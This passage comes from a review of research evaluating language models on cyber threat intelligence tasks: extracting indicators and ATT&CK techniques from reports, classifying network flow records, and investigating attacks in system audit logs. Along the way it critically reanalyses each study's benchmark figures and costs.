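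Some of these details changed from run to run, even at temperature zero, because tiny rounding differences in the calculation can change the answer in a close case. A typical close case is an address in an unexplained list at the end of a report. If the report is mostly about the servers from which attackers control their malware, one analyst will label the address as such a server and a stricter analyst will leave the field empty. SentinelOne therefore counted both answers as correct where its experts agreed that the report was ambiguous. On this account, a changed answer is often a useful sign that the evidence is thin, which a program that asks the model only once would miss.

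### The work of threat analysts

Filling in a form is a small part of an analyst's job. *CyberThreat-Eval*, from researchers at Microsoft and two Hong Kong universities, takes its tasks from the daily work of the threat intelligence team at a large technology company. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that they had fine-tuned on security data. All four models were old when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

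In triage, a model accepts or rejects each of 488 articles. The published recall scores imply that experts had accepted 99 of them. Given the full text, GPT-4o accepted all 99, but its precision was only 0.30, so it accepted about 326 articles in total. Analysts would have had a third fewer articles to read without losing any that the experts had accepted. The most selective result came from o3-mini working from short descriptions, with a precision of 0.40, but it missed nine of the 99.

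The models also gave each accepted article a priority from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Analysts look up the priority in a grid of threats and targets, where an attack on one company through a previously unknown flaw gets a 1 and secret cryptocurrency mining gets a 3. The models matched the analysts' priority 55–60% of the time.

In the search stage, each model started from one article and looked for other pages about the same incident. Over 55 articles, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages with new information per article, o3-mini found 3.0, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o found 0.4. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model relied more on what it had already learned, which would hurt its performance on this task. Another language model judged whether each page added new information, which did not have to be important to count.

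Results varied most in drafting. GPT-4o extracted indicators with a precision of 0.82, and o3-mini with a precision of 0.85. For ATT&CK techniques, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23, while o3-mini had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.18. An analyst who started from GPT-4o's list of techniques would have to delete nearly three-quarters of it and find more than three-quarters of the correct techniques themselves.

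Some of the wrong indicators were real strings that a model had mislabeled. In one example, a model reported the identifier of a source code change as the hash of a malicious file, which it resembles. Models can also fail to copy indicators exactly. Peterson (2025), in *Trust But Verify*, a paper from the SANS security training institute, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert 200 indicators into STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence. Every output was valid STIX, but both models often omitted or altered file hashes. A hash with one wrong character won't match the file it was meant to identify, but it still looks valid. Since hashes and network addresses have fixed formats, an ordinary pattern-matching program can copy them reliably, leaving the model to work out what they were for.

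The researchers also had the models write short accounts of the attackers and of the incident's cause. Automatic measures grade such summaries by comparing them with a reference text. ROUGE-L measures how many words the two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares the meanings of their words. In a trial with two summaries about a Russian group called Water Gamayun, the BERTScores were almost equal (0.710 and 0.715), and the shorter summary had the higher ROUGE-L score (0.342 against 0.306). The experts called the shorter one sparse and preferred the longer one, which had more background on the group.

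The benchmark uses GPT-4o to score each account from 1 to 5 on six criteria that analysts care about: relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution to sources. After two rounds of corrections to its instructions, GPT-4o agreed with experts more than 95% of the time on about 100 articles. A preferred summary can still be inaccurate, though. The longer summary dates the group's activity to April 2024, which is not in the reference article, so a reader would have to check it elsewhere.

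By these criteria, the models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at describing who was behind it. GPT-4o scored 3.5 for accuracy on causes and 1.5 on attackers, and o3-mini scored 4.6 and 3.7. The researchers also say fine-tuning greatly improved the profiles of attackers, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o and o3-mini scored within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria, which again suggests that a column was copied.

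The company's analysts use a tool called TRA that adds web searches, checks against a database of known malicious files, and the analysts' corrections. With o3-mini, TRA raised precision for techniques from 0.35 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.18 to 0.16. The researchers report a 26-point gain in precision for indicators, but their own table shows gains of 2 to 5 points. One analyst was impressed that TRA had found that many of the hijacked routers came with an administrator account and a blank password, which the analyst had missed in several articles.

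### Better methods and newer models

Most later studies of technique extraction still use models from 2024 and 2025. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, split 83 incident reports into 2,076 sentences, 38% of which describe no technique. The best of seven open models, DeepSeek-V2.5, had an F1 of 0.22. Some models assigned techniques to sentences that describe none. For example, Llama 3.1 70B labelled a sentence saying that something "was likely to evade detection logic based around command line execution" as Hijack Execution Flow, apparently because of the words "evade" and "execution". Giving Llama the relevant MITRE pages raised its F1 to 0.32, whereas changing the temperature made almost no difference.

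Splitting the work into separate steps can help far more. On 150 full reports, GPT-4o had an F1 of 58% when Cheng, Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step. Their method, *CTI2TTP*, used the same model but first had it list every action in the report. A program then found the sentences behind each action, and the model proposed several techniques and checked each one against those sentences and MITRE's definition. F1 rose to 87%, and recall rose from 51% to 96%. The team built both the method and the test, so an outside trial might find a smaller gain. Still, the result shows that GPT-4o could identify many of the techniques it had missed when simply told to reason step by step.

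Newer models have improved less than one might expect. In October 2026, *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) reran the 2025 study's reports through two cheap Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. On the 93 test reports, the three models found 86–90% of the CVEs, about the same as GPT-4o and its rivals in 2024. The two cheap models found 96–98% of the threat groups.

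Precision on CVEs was only 0.06 to 0.07. Qian counted every CVE that a model listed, while the answer key contains only the main ones, at most two per report. GLM listed 15 per report on average. The drop from a precision of around 0.7 in 2024 therefore does not mean that models have become ten times worse.

Qian then had two other language models label a sample of 360 extra items. When the sample was weighted to represent the models' whole output, 66% of the items were background mentions unrelated to the incident, and 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the key. Only about 1% had no support in the report. This agrees with Mezzi and colleagues' suspicion about background material. A check for invented CVE numbers would therefore catch almost none of the errors, because nearly all the numbers are real and appear in the text.

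The newer models were still badly overconfident. When asked to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, they usually gave 80 or more, but only 5% to 32% of the answers were right. For CVEs, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these ratings was at least 0.84. Some of this measured overconfidence comes from the strict answer key, since an item that isn't in the key is marked wrong even if it belongs to the incident.

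Qian got a better signal by sampling each answer five times and using the share of samples that included an item as its confidence. This brought the ECE for CVEs down to between 0.16 and 0.21. It also helped rank the items. For all three kinds of fact, the 30% of items that the two cheap models repeated most often had a precision at least ten points above the average. An analyst with little time could start with those items, though fewer than 20% of even the top-ranked CVEs were correct by the strict key.

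Repetition measures whether the model reads the report the same way each time. Qian showed this by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence stated that the attackers had used a made-up CVE, the two cheap models listed it in 96–100% of cases, with about as much confidence as they had in the real one. These answers matched the altered reports. When the sentence instead described the made-up CVE as unrelated to the case, DeepSeek still listed it 27% of the time and GLM 4.5%. Asking again may expose an answer that the model is unsure of, but an error in the report will recur every time, and finding it requires a second source.

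## Judging network traffic from flow records

A flow record is a row of numbers with a protocol name or two, unlike the prose of a threat report, which language models handle well. Researchers have tried giving flow records to language models anyway, partly because companies keep these records for nearly every connection. Another reason is that a model that could judge a flow from its pre-training knowledge alone would need no labelled examples.

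### From a row of numbers to a verdict

Turning a record into text takes a short program. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, describe each flow in a line of rounded values and put a few warning flags in front of it. For the SharePoint request at 02:14, a shortened prompt in their style might look like this:

```
Decide whether this network flow is an attack or benign.
Flags: asymmetry_high=0  packet_rate_high=0  rare_service=0  short_burst=0
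Flow:  protocol=tcp  service=https  duration=1.8s  packet_rate=13.9/s  byte_ratio=1.61
```

The program has already divided 25 packets by 1.8 seconds, and the visitor's bytes by the server's. Fixed rules set the flags, which mark lopsided traffic, high packet rates, short bursts, rare services, implausible connection timing and odd "time to live" values (a counter that falls by one at each router). The researchers based the cut-offs on their exploration of the data and on analysts' rules of thumb.

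A formal grammar then restricts every reply to the same form, such as `{"prediction": "benign", "p_attack": 0.2}`, so that a program can read it. The attack probability in the reply can still be wrong.

Finally, the program compares `p_attack` with a threshold. It classifies this flow as benign at 0.5, but as an attack at 0.15, which Rehman and colleagues used in one run. They chose the threshold by trying different values on a small set of labelled flows and keeping the one that gave the highest F1. They call this calibration, although it doesn't change the scores.

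No threshold can make up for information missing from the flow record. "Benign" is a reasonable but wrong answer to the prompt above. The prompt omits the content of the request, so it doesn't show that the visitor sent 7,841 bytes of form data to a vulnerable page. An analyst would need a packet capture to see that. The prompt also omits whether this address has visited before and that the server contacted an outside machine eight seconds later. It doesn't give the role of either machine, information the analyst used to recognise the company's own vulnerability scanner.

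Floods of traffic are easier to detect because their flow records contain extreme values. Port scans are intermediate in difficulty. A scan is obvious across a thousand flows, but a single flow may look like a failed connection. Some data sets therefore add counts of recent similar connections to each record.

### General models and pre-training knowledge

Early results were poor. In their 2024 test, Houssel and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B flows written as pairs such as "L4_DST_PORT: 80" and asked them to label each flow as an attack or benign with a 1 or a 0. They averaged the recall for attacks and the recall for benign flows, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 53% on one data set and 51% on another, and Llama scored 41% and 50%.

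In its explanations, Llama was best at recognising ordinary traffic. Besides the mistakes described earlier, it treated port 0 as a sign of attack, although protocols without ports can produce that value. It also could not explain a SYN flood, a common attack that opens many connections without completing them. The researchers observed that it treated each odd value as a separate clue and rarely combined several to recognise an attack.

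Rehman and colleagues tested whether flags, a grammar and a tuned threshold would help. They used small open models from 2023 and 2024 on UNSW-NB15, a public data set from an Australian university whose test file has 82,332 flows. Their zero-shot prompts contain only the task, and their few-shot prompts add one or two labelled flows. The table also includes conventional classifiers they trained on the data set's 175,341 training flows. The best of these, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

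| Detector | Test flows | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | not stated | 9% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, zero-shot | not stated | 46% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions and flags | 200 | 79% | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B, few-shot, flags, tuned threshold | 1,000 | 70% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flags, no tuned threshold | 2,000 | 50% | 0.43 |
| Qwen, flags, threshold of 0.15 | 1,700 | 56% | 0.69 |
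| Random forest | 82,332 | 87% | 0.89 |
| Linear support vector machine | 82,332 | 93% | 0.92 |
| XGBoost | 82,332 | 95% | 0.95 |

Mistral's 9%, far worse than guessing, is exactly what a model would score by answering "benign" every time on a sample with 9% benign flows. The other published scores for that run fit this explanation. Qwen 3B's zero-shot scores also match those of a model that always gives the same answer, so neither model was judging the flows.

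The F1 of 0.69 is nearly as uninformative. With the threshold at 0.15, Qwen caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 benign flows. A program that labeled every flow an attack would have had an F1 of 0.67 on the same sample. The few-shot run on 1,000 flows has almost the same F1, but its accuracy of 70% shows that it distinguished some attacks from benign traffic.

The method's score fell from 79% on 200 flows to 50% on a larger sample, so something other than sample size must have differed between the runs, such as the prompt, the flags or the mix of flows. Rehman and colleagues conclude that the method gets worse as the number of test flows grows, but the model judges each flow separately, so a larger sample only makes the measurement more precise. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, because the 79% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

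The flags may also explain much of the best result. The researchers found that the model missed attacks when few flags were set, and raised false alarms when lopsided traffic coincided with a rare service. If a model mostly repeats the flags, a handful of rules could do the same job with less computation.

*Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) reports similar results for Mistral 7B on 300 flows from a 5G test network. Its zero-shot accuracy was 65%. When the prompt included one benign and one malicious example, the model labelled every flow malicious, yet its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.75 because 61% of the flows were attacks. On the 118 benign flows, the zero-shot prompt produced 29 false alarms when the model ran on the researchers' own machine and 117 when it ran through an online service. XGBoost made 65 mistakes on about 243,000 flows.

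These comparisons favour conventional classifiers in one respect, because the classifiers learned from many thousands of labelled flows while the language models had at most two. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) gave both kinds of detector the same few examples. They tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model launched in September 2026 that returns probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. The 2,000 test flows come from NSL-KDD, an old public data set, and 300 of them belong to attack types missing from its training file. The rates of benign flows flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall.

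| Detector | Labelled examples | Attacks found | New attack types found | Benign flows flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 80% | 69% | 6% | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5 | 83% | 71% | 7% | 0.880 |
| Jev | 0 | 65% | 62% | 2% | 0.782 |
| Jev | 5 | 78% | 75% | 5% | 0.856 |
| Random forest | 5 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0.748 |
| Random forest | 40 | 95% | 91% | 32% | 0.865 |
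| Random forest | full training file | 63% | 26% | 2% | 0.765 |

Gemini's zero-shot result is the best evidence so far that pre-training can help with records like these. It is far above chance and far better than the result of a random forest given five examples. But part of the improvement since 2024 may come from the data, because NSL-KDD records include fields taken from the content of a connection, such as the number of failed logins, which ordinary flow records lack.

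Gemini's lead over the fully trained forest is also less impressive than it looks. Severo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector. They also measured how well each detector ranks attacks above benign flows, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On that measure, the forest scored 0.964 and Gemini 0.959. With a lower threshold, the forest would have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

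Both models had trouble detecting new attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine, such as by guessing a password. With examples in the prompt, Gemini found 0% to 7% of them and Jev found 15% to 26%. These intrusions can look like normal logins, and they are often the ones a company most needs to catch.

### Language models trained on traffic

Fine-tuning on labelled flows produces much better scores, but those scores are weak evidence of what a model learned in pre-training. Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, separated the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, small models from 2019 and 2021, on flows from a network of smart-home devices. They started one version of each model from its pre-trained weights and another from random weights, so that the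 second had never learned any language.

| F1, attack or benign | Pre-trained on text | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10,000 flows per class | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| GPT-Neo, 10,000 flows per class | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| GPT-2, 50,000 flows per class | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| GPT-Neo, 50,000 flows per class | 0.962 | 0.959 |

Pre-training raised scores by at most two points, and by 0.3 or less with the larger training set. Extra pre-training on years of unlabelled connection logs did not consistently help. XGBoost scored 0.967 and 0.970 when trained on the same two sets. The language models tested are too small to have learned much about security, so a larger one might benefit more from pre-training. But these results give little reason to think that pre-training on language helps once labelled flows are plentiful.

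The training method matters as well. Houssel and colleagues had also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to 50,000 flows, using methods designed to teach a model which of two answers people prefer, and its average recall never exceeded 59%. GPT-2 is a far weaker model, so its success in the later study suggests that those methods were a poor fit for the task, although the two teams used different data.

Identifying the type of an attack is harder than detecting one. In *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B had an F1 of 0.71 and Mistral 7B had 0.70. The Llama model often confused scan types with similar traffic.

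A near-perfect score on one network may not carry over to another. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) compared XGBoost with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on two public data sets. When trained and tested on the same network, both had F1 scores between 0.97 and 1.00, within half a point of each other. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS2018, both still found 87% of attacks, but XGBoost flagged 27% of benign flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%. When trained on CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, both missed at least 96% of attacks. The attacks in CIC-IDS2018 are mostly floods and password guessing, so detectors trained on it may have learned to associate attacks with heavy traffic.

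XGBoost's advantage in the first direction is probably overstated, because Atif and Ali chose which fields to keep based on XGBoost's performance on the Canadian data, then used those fields to compare the two models on the same data.

RoBERTa did better than XGBoost in a simulation of an attacker trying to blend in. The simulation moved the numbers in each attack flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. At the halfway point, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.94 and XGBoost's was 0.77. A real attacker might not be able to produce such flows, since changing the traffic can break the attack. RoBERTa's scores also come from a single training run.

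*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) cites a survey that reached a similar conclusion about unfamiliar attacks. The survey found that few-shot prompting is not accurate enough to replace current detectors, and that fine-tuned models do well on known attacks but much worse on unknown ones.

Training on traffic helps most when telling malicious activity from harmless activity depends on what is normal in a given setting. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) compares general frontier models with ShieldNet, a model trained to spot malicious software tools from the network events they cause when an AI agent uses them. The frontier models recognised textbook patterns, such as bursts of lookups for random web addresses, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. But two of them flagged 28% and 27% of harmless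 tools, 12 to 13 times ShieldNet's rate. Many of the malicious connections looked like the agent's own encrypted calls to online services, so only a model that has learned which connections a harmless tool makes can tell them apart.

### Artificial traffic and familiar test questions

Nearly all of these scores come from traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory, and a detector can learn patterns created by the laboratory setup. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the benign and the malicious traffic. The time-to-live value depends partly on the sender's operating system and its distance in the network, so it can reveal which machine sent a flow. A detector that learns this pattern will score well without learning to recognize attacks. Rehman and colleagues included time-to-live values and a flag for unusual ones in their prompts, which may have raised their language models'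 scores in the same way.

Atif and Ali found that removing the obvious clue, the time-to-live fields, was not enough to make XGBoost work well on both networks. Its F1 was 0.997 on UNSW-NB15 but 0.05 on the Canadian network. Removing packet lengths too lowered the second score to 0.03. It rose to 0.81 only after they also removed three fields that describe TCP connections. The score on UNSW-NB15 hardly changed throughout, so testing on it alone would not have revealed the problem.

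Nearly identical flows in both the training and test files can also inflate scores, because a classifier can succeed by memorizing them. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) gives this warning about UNSW-NB15.

Language models may have seen these data sets and their labels in training, because both have been on the public web for years. Severo and colleagues' results hint at this. Without any examples, Gemini found 84% of the attacks whose types appear in NSL-KDD's training file and 69% of the others, a gap of 15 points. The gap was 7 points for an anomaly detector that had learned only from benign flows and 4 points for Jev, so the difficulty of the other attacks may not fully explain Gemini's gap. Gemini may have picked up something about the older attack types from its training text.

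Attacks are also far more common in these tests than in real traffic. They make up 56% of Severo and colleagues' sample and 61% of the 5G data. Atif and Ali resampled their two data sets from 4% and 12% attacks to 50% to make the networks comparable. Gemini's zero-shot precision of 95% depends on this high share of attacks. With the same error rates and 100 attacks in a million flows, as in the earlier base-rate example, only about one alarm in 700 would be real.

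### The cost of a verdict

The researchers measured speed on very different machines, so only the large gaps in this table mean much:

| Detector | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (Mehavilla and colleagues) | Server processor | About 1.5 million flows per second |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned (Mehavilla and colleagues) | Small graphics card | About 105 flows per second |
| Llama 3 8B (Houssel and colleagues) | Graphics card | About 70 flows per second |
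| Qwen 3B and 7B (Rehman and colleagues) | Older graphics card | Hundreds to a few thousand flows per hour |
| Mistral 7B (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani) | Laptop-class processor | 10 seconds per flow |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Severo and colleagues) | Online service | 2.0–2.7 seconds per flow |
| Jev (Severo and colleagues) | Online service | 0.3 seconds per flow |

At list prices, a million verdicts from Gemini cost $1,068 without examples and $3,035 with eight examples of each traffic category, since every prompt repeats the examples. A million verdicts from Jev cost $43 without examples and $295 with them.

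Houssel and colleagues say that a detector has to handle hundreds or thousands of flows per second. At 1,000 per second, a network produces 86.4 million flows a day. Gemini would cost about $92,000 a day without examples and would need roughly 2,200 requests running at once to keep up. Jev would cost about $3,700 a day. Prices may fall, but that would not reduce false alarms. At the false-alarm rate in Severo and colleagues' test, Gemini would flag about five million benign flows a day.

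Many designs therefore run a conventional detector first and send the language model only the traffic that detector flags or cannot classify. In *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (2026), the model receives only events that a classifier cannot label confidently, after a program has compared them with stored cases. The system accepts the model's verdict if the model's confidence passes a threshold. If the model answers "attack" with less confidence, the program combines the model's score with the classifier's, which gets a weight of 0.2. If a first detector forwarded 1% of the flows in the example above, Gemini's bill would fall to about $920 a day.

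Rehman et al., Mehavilla et al. and Severo et al. each suggest a version of this arrangement, but none tested it. The arrangement can't recover an attack that the first detector labels benign with high confidence. In Severo et al.'s test, the fully trained random forest labelled 74% of the flows from new attack types as benign, so a language model that reviewed only its alarms would not have received those flows.

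A language model that reviews the same flow record as a conventional classifier may also be less accurate. When trained on plenty of labelled flows from the same network, XGBoost beat every language model that researchers compared with it on this task, except under simulated evasion. Language models are more promising for classifying alerts that come with more evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 34 of 35 alerts from a public data set, but only five were real attacks and it missed one of them.

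## Finding attacks in system audit logs

An audit log contains much more text than a flow record, including program names and commands that a language model may recognise from pre-training. Audit logs are also enormous. A Windows computer produced 1.8 million log lines in one three-minute test.

That test is part of AuditBench, which Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues built to measure how well models investigate attacks in these logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tests five models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

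### One event in two forms

The benchmark supplies logs in two forms. The raw form is whatever the operating system's logging tool wrote. This invented example from a Linux server is a single event:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1752286455.317:8812): arch=c000003e syscall=257 success=yes
  exit=3 a0=ffffff9c a1=55d0c8 a2=441 a3=1b6 items=2 ppid=4120 pid=4133 auid=1000
  uid=0 gid=0 euid=0 tty=pts0 comm="bash" exe="/usr/bin/bash"
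type=CWD msg=audit(1752286455.317:8812): cwd="/root"
type=PATH msg=audit(1752286455.317:8812): item=0 name="/root/.ssh/" nametype=PARENT
type=PATH msg=audit(1752286455.317:8812): item=1 name="/root/.ssh/authorized_keys"
  nametype=NORMAL
```

The second form comes from a program that turns the log into a graph, in which processes, files and network connections are the nodes and actions are the edges between them. Each edge becomes one line of text (wrapped here):

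```
(1752286455.317) [P17]{type=process, name=bash, pid=4133, uid=0}
  -> [E902]{operation=open, flags=append}
  -> [F44]{type=file, path=/root/.ssh/authorized_keys}
```

Both forms record that a command shell with administrator rights opened the list of keys accepted for logging in to the administrator's account, to add to it. An intruder who adds a key can come back without a password, but an administrator setting up a new laptop would leave the same record.

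The edge form saves the most space on Windows, where it reduced those 1.8 million lines to 3,189. On Linux the reduction was often only three- to fivefold.

### The AuditBench scores

The 51 scenarios cover four tasks. One is alert triage, and in the other three the model looks for persistence (ways for an intruder to get back in), lateral movement (connections that give control of another machine) and exfiltration (theft of data).

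Anand and colleagues recorded 25 scenarios on their own virtual machines. Five were benign, including one in which a user read email and played Sudoku. The other 26 came from OpTC, a public collection of logs from a mock attack that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran on a network. Ten of these were benign, and the researchers built five of those around false alarms from Velox, a conventional detector.

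A program cuts each log into chunks of 400 edges or 1,000 raw lines, and the model judges each chunk separately. These are the results on OpTC, with the number of false alarms after each semicolon:

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (5 attacks, 145 benign chunks) | 5; 12 | 5; 12 | 5; 116 | 5; 115 | 5; 24 |
| Lateral movement (19) | 1; 3 | 3; 12 | 6; 33 | 7; 30 | 1; 15 |
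| Persistence (4) | 3; 3 | 3; 7 | 4; 34 | 3; 22 | 2; 18 |
| Exfiltration (2) | 2; 0 | 2; 0 | 2; 22 | 2; 10 | 2; 4 |

All five models caught all five attacks in triage, but this is weak evidence that the Gemini models can recognise attacks. An attack counted as caught if the model flagged any of its three to seven chunks. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80% of the benign chunks, and flagging at random at that rate would probably have caught every attack. GPT-5 flagged only 8% of the benign chunks. Random flagging at that rate would catch all five attacks about once in 200 tries, so chance clearly doesn't explain GPT-5's result.

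Even GPT-5 would be hard to use in practice, because it raised nearly two false alarms per minute of log on the 145 benign chunks, which cover only 400 seconds of activity. The rate might be lower on ordinary logs, because half of the benign scenarios had already triggered false alarms in another detector.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on lateral movement in OpTC, finding 7 of 19 cases. Both Gemini models had found all five cases on the researchers' own machines. The difference may be because the OpTC intruders mostly moved between computers with Windows' built-in remote administration tools, which legitimate administrators also use.

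The published false-positive rates for the three tasks other than triage look very low because Anand and colleagues divide by the number of log lines. Flash raised 30 false alarms in 61,121 lines, a rate of 0.05%, but only 7 of its 37 alarms were real.

The benchmark has so few attacks that one persistence case on OpTC changes a model's score by 25 percentage points, and one exfiltration case changes it by 50. The table is therefore better evidence of the models' general habits than of their ranking.

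### Model size and prompts

Larger models did not reliably outperform smaller ones. On the edge form, the best of the three smaller models had a higher F1 than the best of the two larger ones in four of eight comparisons and tied in two. Some of this is an artefact, because picking the best of three models rather than two favours the smaller group.

Each model's threshold for raising an alarm explains the results better than its size does. The two Gemini models differ in size but flagged almost the same number of benign chunks. GPT-5, by contrast, rated some lateral movements too low. The models rate each finding as low, medium or high suspicion, and Anand and colleagues count only the high ones. When they also counted the medium ones, GPT-5's total across both sets of scenarios rose from 2 of 24 lateral movements to 9, with about 16 more false alarms. The same change made its triage much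 worse, adding 28 percentage points to the share of benign chunks it flagged, so a team would have to set the threshold separately for each task.

Changing the prompt also had uneven effects. The first prompt defined the task and asked for an explanation. The second described typical attacker behaviour, ruled out common sources of false alarms, asked for evidence for and against, and introduced the three levels of suspicion. Each cell gives the F1 score on all the edge logs with the first prompt, with the second, and with the second when findings of medium suspicion also count (calculated from the published changes). The researchers left GPT-5 out of this comparison because of its cost.

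| Task | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.14 / 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.45 / 0.13 |
| Lateral movement | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Persistence | 0.12 / 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.26 / 0.06 |
| Exfiltration | 0.12 / 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.40 / 0.08 |

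The second prompt more than doubled Llama's triage score but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Most of the gain disappears once medium findings count (the third number in each cell). It therefore probably came more from asking the model to grade its suspicion and ignoring everything below the top grade than from the added detail about each task, which Anand and colleagues credit for most of the gains. Flash's exfiltration score is an exception.

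The best form of log depended on the model too. On the Linux scenarios, the only ones with usable raw logs, Llama 4 Maverick did better with edges on all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs as with edges on all four, and its F1 on persistence was 1.00 with raw logs and 0.47 with edges. The models raised 75 different false alarms on these scenarios, and only one of those alarms occurred with both forms. A team could therefore have a model analyze each log in both forms and keep only the findings that appear with both, although nobody has measured how many real attacks that would discard.

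### What the false alarms had in common

Most false alarms came from only one or two models. Anand and colleagues read the explanations for the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared on the edge logs. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. For example, GPT-5 mini flagged possible password theft because of a script called `invis.vbs` and a batch file called `login_keys_64bit.bat`. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a scheduled task named `clear_logs` as "the most damning evidence".

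In 17 of the 19, the models also cited the order of events, such as one program starting another, and sometimes a large amount of activity in a short time. These are reasonable signs to consider. A script that hides its window and mentions login keys deserves a look, unless it runs on every computer in the company each morning. The prompt did not include the information the models needed to check this.

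Four of the 19 may not be mistakes. They involved actions such as turning off system integrity checks, which DARPA labelled benign but another company's security team might want to investigate.

### Grading the explanations

The explanations for real attacks were mostly accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reference paragraph for each attack from the researchers' notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 by how well the reference supported it, taking off points for contradictions and irrelevant details. The average scores were 3.8 for triage, 4.6 for lateral movement, 4.4 for persistence and 4.2 for exfiltration.

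Google's models don't seem to have benefited from having Google models as graders, since they had the two lowest scores on triage. Two of the researchers also graded 30 explanations by hand. The automatic grade was within one point of their consensus 93% of the time, but the two agreed with each other only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

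Some of the averages rest on very few explanations. GPT-5's perfect 5.0 on lateral movement covers only the two cases it caught. More importantly, Anand and colleagues graded explanations only for attacks the models had correctly identified. An analyst reading an alert doesn't yet know whether the model got it right, and the explanation for `clear_logs` was fluent, detailed and faithful to the log.

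### Cutting down the log and adding a baseline

AuditBench gives the model a few seconds or minutes of log around a known event. In practice, something has to find that event first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, built a system called SHIELD that starts from days of logs and narrows them down in stages:

1. A small neural network, trained only on attack-free logs, scores how unusual each event is. The system keeps at most three 30-minute windows with the highest scores.
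2. A program merges repeated events. Three identical reads of one file become a single row with the first time, the last time and a count of 3.
3. A language model picks out the command lines that look most suspicious.
4. A program adds the processes, files and addresses connected to those commands, up to 500 events.
5. Another program looks up each command in the attack-free logs and adds how often it normally occurs.
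6. The language model writes an account of the attack, assigns ATT&CK tactics to its steps, and lists the malicious processes, files and addresses.

They tested it on recordings from DARPA-E3, an earlier mock attack, with DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) as the language model. The table compares it with Orthrus, a conventional detector from 2025. Each cell gives the number of malicious items found and the number of false alarms:

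| Recording | Malicious items | SHIELD with DeepSeek-R1 | Orthrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 47 | 15; 0 | 16; 15 |
| THEIA | 123 | 68; 3 | 26; 37 |
| TRACE | 756 | 722; 3 | 3; 159 |

This result, with so few false alarms among hundreds of thousands of items, is very different from AuditBench's. Without the lookup of normal activity in step 5, DeepSeek-R1 found only 4 of the 123 malicious items in THEIA, so the record of normal behaviour helped it recognise attacks as well as dismiss harmless events.

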